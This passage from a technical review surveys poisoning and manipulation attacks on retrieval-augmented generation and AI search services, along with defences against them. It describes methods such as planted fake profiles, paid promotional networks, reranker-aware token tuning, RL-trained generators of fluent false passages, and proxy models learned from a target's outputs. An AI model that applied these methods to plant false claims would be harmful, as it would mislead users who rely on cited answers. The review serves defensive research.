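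The largest effects on live services come from subjects that no genuine page covers. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented several people and published profiles of them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger. After checking that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered questions about these people correctly, they used a language model to negate the facts and swap names, then published the altered versions. They also did this for rare species, which do have genuine pages.

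| Subject and service | Altered documents selected | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people, Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species, ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species, Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

The altered text was not tuned on a proxy. The researchers supplied every source about the invented people, so the services had nothing independent to check against. Genuine pages made a big difference, although the sample was small. With five questions per subject, a drop of 15 points may be only about three answers. At least one affected answer was also quite reasonable. When asked about the shape of a frog's snout, Perplexity reported that its sources disagreed.

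The BBC journalist Thomas Germain exploited the same kind of gap in February 2026, as described in his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, reposted on SoylentNews. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Leading AI systems were citing the page as fact within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*.

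A month later, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a commercial service doing something similar with an invented product. Within days, major assistants recommended the product as the best in its category. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the broadcast as background but doesn't explain how the service wrote its texts.

### Live tests with competing pages

Tang and colleagues studied a business that publishes promotional articles for paying clients on Chinese content platforms. Such businesses sell "generative engine optimization" (GEO), the AI-search counterpart of search engine optimisation. The researchers linked 3,755 accounts to the network and inferred that the accounts they analysed had published 466,357 paid articles. The accounts on the video platform Bilibili had a median of nine followers.

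In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants the buying questions that these articles target. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 distinct cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including copies on other sites and every page that names a client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a separate set of 334 answers from eight assistants, the network's clients appeared in 52% and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%.

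These are ordinary articles, often rankings with the client at the top, and the study found no sign that anyone tuned them on a model. It can't show how often the assistants would have named the same brands without the articles. Clients that published more were not named more often, which is some evidence against the idea that publishing more is enough to get a client named more often.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested a different form of transfer. They collected 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam page that appeared in Google's top 50 results for that query, then ran the queries on nine AI search products. On average, 15.7% of the attempts ended before any search. Retrieval stopped 98.2% of the rest, and the final answer left out 85.2% of the pages that remained:

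$$(1-0.157)\times(1-0.982)\times(1-0.852)\approx 0.0022$$

Only about 0.22% of the spam pages were cited as sources. This low rate can't all be credited to good defences. An ordinary page in 40th place on Google might not appear in an AI product's results either, and the study didn't test ordinary pages at similar ranks as a control. ChatGPT also didn't search for 75.8% of the queries, in most cases because it treated the query as a statement instead of a request to search.

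The researchers also built 450 websites promoting invented brands and asked the products for recommendations from those sites only. One group of sites contained search queries that GPT-4o-mini had predicted the products would generate from the user's request. GPT-4o-mini was thus a proxy for the query-rewriting stage, but not for the search model. On Perplexity, sites with predicted queries made up 20% of the sites retrieved, and plain sites made up 7%. On Perplexica, an open-source product, the shares were 8% and 20% respectively. Sites with shorter paragraphs did best on most of the products.

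Those percentages are shares of all the successful sites, not success rates. The sites also competed only with one another, which is much easier than competing with the whole web.

### Success without an attacker

False or harmful pages can end up in an AI system's answer even if nobody designed them to influence one. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how Perplexity reported a Google search update that never happened, citing two marketing blogs with AI-generated articles. Most likely, one site's software generated the false story and other sites copied it.

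Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, likewise found that AI search engines quoted malicious content and cited malicious websites. In November, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi had asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The report gives no indication that the sites' owners had tuned their text for AI search. Live tests therefore need the same control with untuned text as the transfer tests between embedding models.

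The table records how the text came about in each deliberate attempt to influence a live service.

| Test | Services | Origin of the text | Tuned on a proxy model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Perplexity | Written and revised by a language model | Yes, using rankings |
| Nestaas and colleagues | Bing, Perplexity | Specially written pages | No |
| Choi and colleagues | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Altered facts, written up by a language model | No |
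| Germain | ChatGPT, Google | Written by hand | No |
| Chinese broadcast | Several assistants | Commercial service | Unknown |
| Tang and colleagues | Nine assistants | Paid articles | No sign of it |
| Chen and colleagues, spam pages | Nine products | Existing pages that ranked on Google | No sign of it |
| Chen and colleagues, own sites | Nine products | Written by a language model | Only to predict queries |

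None of these tests used gradients from a proxy embedding model or reranker.

### What the tester cannot see

Query rewriting alone can make a live result hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues examined ten products and found that eight clearly rewrite the user's request. When they entered the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% no longer returned the original spam page. A passage tuned to the user's exact words could therefore fail even if it transfers perfectly to the service's embedding model.

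The publishing site can matter as much as the text. Baidu runs both the Wenxin assistant and the publishing platform Baijiahao. In Tang and colleagues' test, assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that carried articles for the clients, but only four of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Chen and colleagues found that most AI search products favoured popular domains more than Google did. A tuned passage might therefore fail on a new website even if it would succeed on an established platform.

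Filters can stop a text before any ranking model scores it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 refused to open any of Chen and colleagues' 450 test sites, so their refusals are not evidence of how well the text on those sites works. A page's age may also affect its ranking. About half of the network's ranking articles on Bilibili in 2026 had the year in the title, presumably because the sellers think recent pages do better, but none of these live tests isolated the effect of recency.

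Repeating a question can also change the answer. In Tang and colleagues' test, three runs of a question on the same assistant gave the same result, either naming the client or not, in only 71% of cases. Answers also differed between assistants. Gemini repeated a bicycle brand's title of "king" from one of the network's articles, while Google's AI Overviews gave the title to a rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

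Services change between tests, too. A May 2026 article from 24tv.ua, *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool"), reports that Google updated its spam policy after the BBC's report to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Researchers could still plant other invented facts afterwards. Chen and colleagues' results for closed products come from older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, so the same test might give different results now.

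A controlled live test could still measure transfer. The researcher would publish tuned and untuned versions of many pages on comparable sites at the same time, assign the versions at random and ask the same questions about both. The effect of tuning would be the difference in success rates. If untuned pages succeeded 30% of the time and tuning raised this to 40%, a standard approximation for the number of independent pages needed in each group is

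$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{16\times0.35\times0.65}{0.10^2}\approx 364$$

where $p$ is the average success rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. That means publishing more than 700 misleading pages on the open web, which is a good reason for researchers to prefer replayed results or restricted test sites.

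## How attackers adapt and how defenders respond

Many of the drops in attack success measured so far come from attacks that were not designed for the stage that stopped them. A determined attacker would change the method. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed to get past a defence the attacker knows about. A defence's success against older attacks is weak evidence of how well it will do against an adaptive one.

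A simple way to measure adaptation is the share of the lost success that the attacker wins back:

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{S_{\text{adaptive}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{no defence}}-S_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ is the success rate. Two of the rates are for the adaptive and original attacks against the defence, and the third is for the original attack without the defence.

### Adding a reranker to the proxy

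Qian gave SilentRetrieval's token search a second score to maximise:

$$\max_d\;\Bigl[w_1\,s_P(q,d)+w_2\,r_P(q,d)-w_3\max\bigl(0,\text{PPL}(d)-50\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $s_P$ is the similarity computed with Contriever, $r_P$ is a cross-encoder's relevance score, $w_1$ to $w_3$ are weights, and the last term penalises unnatural text as before. For targets with hybrid search, Qian also rewarded overlap with the query's words. The target's reranker was MiniLM-L6. ASR is the share of queries whose answers GPT-4 judged to endorse the false claim.

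| Defence | Measure | Original attack | Adaptive attack | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | HR@10 | 73.2% | 79.4% | 54% |
| Reranker | ASR | 46.8% | 51.2% | 41% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | HR@10 | 67.3% | 71.6% | 25% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | ASR | 41.5% | 44.1% | 16% |

The time to optimise one document rose from 15 minutes to 42 with the reranker, and to 51 with both the reranker and hybrid search. Average perplexity rose only from 32.4 to 34.8 and 35.7 respectively, so the text stayed readable.

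The gains are modest given how much this attacker knows. The proxy reranker comes from the same family as the target's, and both pipelines use Contriever as the retriever. Qian also chose the weights using HR@10 on separate validation queries, with reranking in place. The test therefore measures adaptation without any transfer loss, and an attacker who guessed the wrong reranker would presumably recover less. Qian didn't try the adaptive attack on the two larger rerankers, which did somewhat better against the original attack.

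The results support combining hybrid search with a reranker. A single passage then has to score well on the embedding model, the keyword search and the cross-encoder while staying fluent, and attackers who adapt recover a much smaller share of the effectiveness they lost.

Nie and colleagues report a far stronger attack, CRCP (Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning). GPT-4o first drafts a passage that answers the question with the attacker's answer, in an encyclopaedic style. A gradient-guided search then swaps tokens to maximise

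$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rr}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{coh}}-\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}}$$

The first two terms of the attacker's objective are the similarity of the passage's chunks to the query and the chunks' reranker scores. The search computes both for several chunk sizes because the attacker doesn't know which size the target uses. The boundary term penalises any change in similarity when each chunk boundary is shifted by a random amount. The finished document is a series of short passages that each make sense on their own.

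The coherence term averages the cosine similarity between each word's vector and the query's vector, so it rewards a chunk for staying close to the query throughout. It is misnamed, because it doesn't compare the words with one another.

Tuning for the later stages seems to matter a great deal, since CRCP's ASR of 92.2% on NQ (the share of responses that matched the attacker's answer) fell to 55.8% without the reranker term and 14.2% with the retrieval term alone. But the paper's evidence on how much each term contributes is inconsistent:

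- The text says that removing the coherence term costs 19 points and removing the boundary term costs 11. The table of results implies 49 and 31.
- A note says that ASR stays at 91.5% or higher for reranker weights between 1 and 3. The table above it gives 71.6% for a weight of 1.
- A reranker weight of 0.5 gives 45.7%, which is lower than the 56% for removing the term altogether.

The last result isn't impossible, but it is odd that a little tuning for the reranker should be worse than none.

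Nie and colleagues also say that an attacker without a copy of the target's reranker can substitute one trained on MS MARCO, because attacks transfer strongly between cross-encoders. The table they cite compares loss terms and doesn't test transfer. Another table shows similar success against MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base, but they don't say whether they used the same texts against both rerankers or tuned texts separately for each. The claim is plausible, since CRAFT's sentences transferred between three cross-encoders with almost no loss of success. It probably doesn't extend to LLM rerankers, where CRAFT's success fell by more than half. Nie and colleagues report no separate results for the version that needs only the reranker's scores.

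CRCP's results by chunk size suggest that chunking may be a weaker explanation for PoisonedRAG's fall to 13% than it first seemed. With GPT-4o on NQ and ordinary chunking, CRCP's ASR was 80–85% for chunks of 128 characters, 85–88% for 256 and 89–94% for 512. The main result of 92.2% fits only the last range, so the main test probably used 512-character chunks. Most of PoisonedRAG's texts, at around 250 characters, would have fitted whole into chunks of that size.

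CRCP and the attack in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* both start from a convincing document, so the later edits should need to accomplish less. Qian's and CRCP's results differ too much to give a single estimate of the gain from reranker-aware tuning. An independent test of CRCP against Qian's reranker would be the obvious next step.

### Training on several proxies

A passage tuned on one embedding model can exploit that model's quirks, so an attacker can use several models and keep only what works on all of them. *Confundo* takes this approach. Instead of optimising each passage separately, it trains a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write them. The model writes texts for a question, receives a reward for each, and gradually shifts towards texts with higher rewards:

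$$R=R_{\text{ret}}+R_{\text{gen}}+R_{\text{lex}}+R_{\text{ppl}}$$

The retrieval reward adds a BM25-based score to the average similarity on three embedding models (BGE-small, MiniLM and Contriever). For the generation reward, an untrained copy of Qwen3-0.6B receives the text as its only context, and the reward is 1 if its response contains the attacker's answer. The third term repeats both checks on rephrased questions, and the last rewards low perplexity.

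The training cuts each text in two at a random point, scores both halves and counts the better one, whereas CRCP's training uses a set of chunk sizes. The model learns to write texts in which at least one half still works alone.

This attacker needs no access to the target and sends it no queries. The study doesn't report the total resources used for training, but after training, each new text takes one call to a very small model, compared with 42 minutes for Qian's adaptive attack. The generator also works on questions outside its training set. In this study, ASR is the share of questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. On news questions, ASR was 83% for those the generator was trained on and 74% for new ones. A generator trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same new news questions.

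Unlike most transfer studies, *Confundo* compares its adversarial texts with similar texts from the same model before training. The untrained model rarely succeeded with the same instructions, and larger untrained models did little better, so training made a difference, at least on this target. However, the target's default retriever, BGE-small, is one of the three proxies, so the headline ASR of 88% does not measure transfer between embedding models. E5 provides better evidence of transfer because it was not used in training and still retrieved nearly all of the texts.

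Removing parts of the reward gives some idea of what the model learned. Without the retrieval reward, the system still retrieved 66% of the texts, and the attack success rate with Llama 3 was 61%. Surprisingly, retrieval fell to 5% without the generation reward, which is meant to encourage texts that change the answer. These texts had very low perplexity, so the model may have started writing bland, fluent sentences that weren't about the question.

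*Confundo* also reports that the attack still works against a large BGE reranker, with ASR falling from 88% to 78%, although the training included no reranker. The study's explanation is that the order of the retrieved entries hardly affects the answer, which suggests that the reranker may have reordered only the three chunks that the language model received anyway. If so, it could not have removed an adversarial chunk, and the result may be weaker evidence than it looks. Having the reranker choose three chunks from 50 candidates would be a much harder test for the attack.

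Rewording the retrieved text is one possible defence against wording tuned on many proxies. In another test, a language model rewrote the retrieved chunks before the answering model saw them. With Llama 3 as the answering model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88% to 76%, and to 73% when the system also reworded the question. With Qwen3 8B, it fell only to 83% even when both were reworded. This defence can help only to a limited extent, because a faithful rewrite keeps the false claim.

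### Learning a proxy from the target's results

An attacker who can query the target system can train a proxy to imitate it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with a retriever and a reranker that they treated as one black box. They sent it queries, recorded the final rankings, and trained a new embedding model to score the top result above the others.

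They then replaced up to 50 words per document with synonyms, guided by the proxy's gradients. The test used 500 queries and 3.2 million web documents, and the documents chosen for editing all started outside the top 100. The edits brought 69.9% of them into the first search's top 100. Using the target's own retriever as the proxy raised this only to 71.1%, so the attack lost almost nothing in transfer. Both figures are far above the near-zero rates for token strings, although this attack was easier because it started with readable documents and a proxy trained on queries from the same benchmark as the target.

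The reranker then undid nearly all of it. Of the documents that reached the top 100, only 2.1% made the final top ten:

$$0.699\times 0.021\approx 0.015$$

About 1.5% of the attacks would therefore have reached a system that forwards ten results. The proxy had learned from the reranker's ordering, but it was still an embedding model, and Liu and colleagues used it only to get documents through the first search. Synonyms can move a document closer to a query without making it answer the query.

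*The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to RAG, where the attacker sees far fewer results. The target system shows the three documents behind each answer. The attacker trains a rough proxy on the results of 6,837 queries, then refines it on 20 more examples to separate the top three from near misses. Training takes about four hours. The attacker then trains a second model to choose which words to replace in a document, using the proxy's scores and the target's own language model as feedback. This step takes one to 15 minutes per question.

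The refinement shows how much proxy quality matters. The table gives results for 100 factual questions answered by Llama 3. F1 measures how closely the proxy's top three match the target's, and ASR is the share of questions for which the attack produced a wrong answer.

| Proxy | Agreement with target (F1) | Document reaches top three | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 27% | 30% | 21% |
| Refined | 59% | 65% | 45% |

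Both success rates roughly doubled along with the agreement between the proxy and the target. This is unusually direct evidence that attacks transfer better when the proxy is closer to the target. Attacks using the refined proxy succeeded at similar rates on Qwen2.5 (44%) and GPT-4o (40%).

Song and colleagues say the attack also works on systems with reranking, with an attack success rate above 40% on 50 queries. They used coCondenser as the reranker, which is an embedding model that compares separate vectors, so the result doesn't show whether the attack works against cross-encoders, which were the obstacle for Liu and colleagues.

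*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees ten results. To get more training data, the attacker submits each result as a new query, so one original query leads to 11 searches. The attacker then attaches a relevant document from these results to the target document and replaces words with synonyms. Attaching relevant text should raise the target document's similarity even without tuning, so some of the attack's success probably doesn't depend on the proxy.

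Attackers can also work without a proxy. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning against a black-box system, with the system's responses as feedback. The attack does not have to transfer, because the attacker trains on the target itself. However, a response is only useful feedback on a document already in the index, so the attacker has to upload documents repeatedly as well as query the system repeatedly.

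The natural defence is to limit queries. At 200 a day, the 6,857 queries that Song and colleagues needed would take 34 days, although an attacker with ten accounts could finish in four. None of these studies tested a query limit or monitoring for unusual query patterns. Hiding the retrieved documents would remove the attacker's training data, but also stop honest users from checking an answer against its sources. Neither measure helps if the attacker can buy scores from the same commercial reranker elsewhere. Slower indexing and a review of new documents would do more against an attacker who learns from responses.

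### Persuasive text without tuned tokens

The simplest adaptation is to stop tuning tokens and write a convincing false document. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues designed AuthChain to work with just one such document. According to *Confundo*, AuthChain matches the document to the question, builds a chain of supporting evidence and adds signs of authority. In *Confundo*'s tests, AuthChain's attack success rate was 54% without a reranker and 55% with one, so the reranker did not reduce it. *Confundo*'s own attack had a higher success rate in both cases.

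If fluent false claims work this well, tuning on a proxy may add little. Three studies compare tuned text with a low-effort alternative written for the same question.

| Study | Cheap alternative | Success, cheap text | Success, tuned text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Query words pasted into the document | 61.1% | 69.9% | Reaches the top 100 |
| Song and colleagues | A plain statement of the false answer | 40% | 45% | Changes the answer |
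| Zou and colleagues | The question copied in front of a false passage | 97% | 97% | Changes the answer |

The first two gaps are small, and with 100 questions the second could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the tuned version also had white-box access to the retriever.

The test by Song and colleagues also makes tuning look more necessary than it is. They had GPT-4o write a document supporting the false answer, and asked for another whenever the document already ranked in the top three. An attacker would keep a document that ranked that well.

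The simple texts are easier to detect than the tuned ones. A spam detector at one of its stricter settings caught 70% of the documents with pasted query words but only 23% of those that Liu and colleagues had tuned. Tuning may therefore be more useful for hiding an attack than for raising a document's rank. It could also help an attacker who doesn't know the exact question, since the simple texts in the table all depend on knowing it.

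Training can also produce plain writing. The sample text in *Confundo* is three short sentences that each state the false answer. *Confundo*'s texts have an average perplexity of 13, against 23 for the Harry Potter collection, so a filter for unnatural text would let them through. A person who knew the recipe could probably write something similar by hand. The way of writing transfers because it suits many retrievers and language models, and it is a stretch to call this the transfer of an adversarial optimisation.

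Such text is harder to detect. Qian measured how often each detector flagged three kinds of adversarial passage. PoisonedRAG's texts averaged a perplexity of 413 in this test, so they were probably the tuned version.

| Detector | Token swaps | PoisonedRAG | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a filter | 89.3% | 71.4% | 14.2% |
| Classifier trained on token swaps | 67.8% | 52.3% | 34.2% |
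| Unusual embeddings | 72.4% | 58.9% | 31.6% |
| Human readers | 83.3% | 56.7% | 14.7% |

A perplexity limit of 50 also flags about 5% of ordinary passages, so catching 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's texts is hardly better than guessing. Readers flagged 7.3% of ordinary passages. Qian doesn't give false-alarm rates for the other three methods, and their detection rates could be quite different at the low false-alarm rate that a large collection needs. The fine-tuned detector for shopping pages had the same problem.

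A reranker's score can't fill this gap, so a reranker used as a defence needs some other signal, such as the internal activations that Moradi and colleagues used.

A system can avoid having to judge the text by controlling its sources. It might index only approved publishers, for example, or hold edits from new accounts until someone has checked them. Tuning a passage doesn't help an attacker if the system never accepts their text. But many collections need outside contributions, which a reviewer then has to judge. Qian asked three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia to assess 50 passages from each type of attack. They thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would survive an initial review, compared with 34% for PoisonedRAG and 12% for token swaps. The volunteers saw no account history or citations, which real editors would check. None of the studies here measured how much source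 controls reduce an attack's success.

### Answering from each passage separately

A defender can also accept that some false passages will get through and limit the influence of each. Qian tested passage isolation, in which the language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage. The system then groups answers with the same meaning and returns the most common one.

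The table shows this defence alone and in combination. ASR is again the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to endorse the false claim.

| Defence | ASR | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 41.5% | 120 ms more |
| Isolation, five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Isolation, ten passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| All three, five passages | 25.6% | 6× |
| All three, ten passages | 21.3% | 11× |

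The combined defence cuts the attack's success by more than half, but at six times the response time. The defences seem to work almost independently. If isolation with five passages removed the same proportion of successes after hybrid search and reranking as it did alone, ASR would be

$$57.5\%\times\frac{41.5}{57.5}\times\frac{38.2}{57.5}\approx 27.6\%$$

The measured figure is slightly lower. Going from five passages to ten removes another four points but nearly doubles the response time, so few operators are likely to find it worthwhile.

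Isolation doesn't stop the attack completely because the correct answer may have only one vote in five, the same as a single adversarial passage. Retrieval for an NQ question typically returns one passage with the correct answer, and the remaining passages may give unrelated answers or none. The false answer can then tie with the correct one and win by chance. Isolation should work better in collections that state important facts in several places.

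An attacker could also try to get more votes. Without defences, three SilentRetrieval documents per question raised ASR from 57.5% to 69.2%, but Qian didn't test them against isolation. With all three in the top five, the attacker would have a majority. CRCP might manage this with one document built from several passages that each work alone, because a system that chunks the document could retrieve more than one passage. Allowing only one vote per document or, better, per publisher would be a sensible precaution. Qian also doesn't report how isolation affects accuracy on ordinary questions, and isolation could do badly on any question that needs facts from two passages.

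Nie and colleagues tested CRCP against four published defences that act mainly after retrieval. InstructRAG has the language model write out reasons for relying on the retrieved text, and AstuteRAG combines that text with what the model already knows. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG filter out suspicious passages and then resolve conflicts among the rest. The table summarises 12 results for each defence (four language models on three datasets).

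| Defence | Average ASR | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 89–96% |
| InstructRAG | 80% | 72–86% |
| AstuteRAG | 74% | 70–78% |
| TrustRAG | 73% | 68–79% |
| SeCon-RAG | 74% | 65–79% |

These defences look much weaker than Qian's combination, but the two studies used different attacks and measures of success. Nie and colleagues count responses that match the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong found that this kind of count can hide most of TrustRAG's benefit, because the model often mentions the false answer only to question it. Some of the 73% may be such cases. On the other hand, Nie and colleagues don't report retuning CRCP against any of the four defences, so an attacker who retuned it might succeed more often.

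The next table shows which defences have faced an attack designed to get past them.

| Defence | Adaptive attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Yes, several | Fluent attacks mostly pass |
| Hybrid search | Yes, by Thornton | Retrieved every time, in a small collection |
| Cross-encoder reranker | Yes, by Qian and by Nie and colleagues | ASR of 51% and about 92% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | Yes, by Qian | ASR of 44% |
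| Rewording the question | Yes, in *Confundo* | ASR of 81% |
| Rewording retrieved text | No | – |
| Passage isolation | No | – |
| InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG | None reported | – |
| Query limits and source controls | No test of any kind | – |

Qian's lowest figures, 25.6% and 21.3%, also come from the original attack. If isolation removes the same proportion of the adaptive attack's successes, its 44.1% success rate against hybrid search and reranking would fall to roughly 27% with five passages, slightly above the original attack's 25.6%. This rough estimate covers an attacker who adapts to the search stages but still plants one document per question, and so doesn't try to win the vote.
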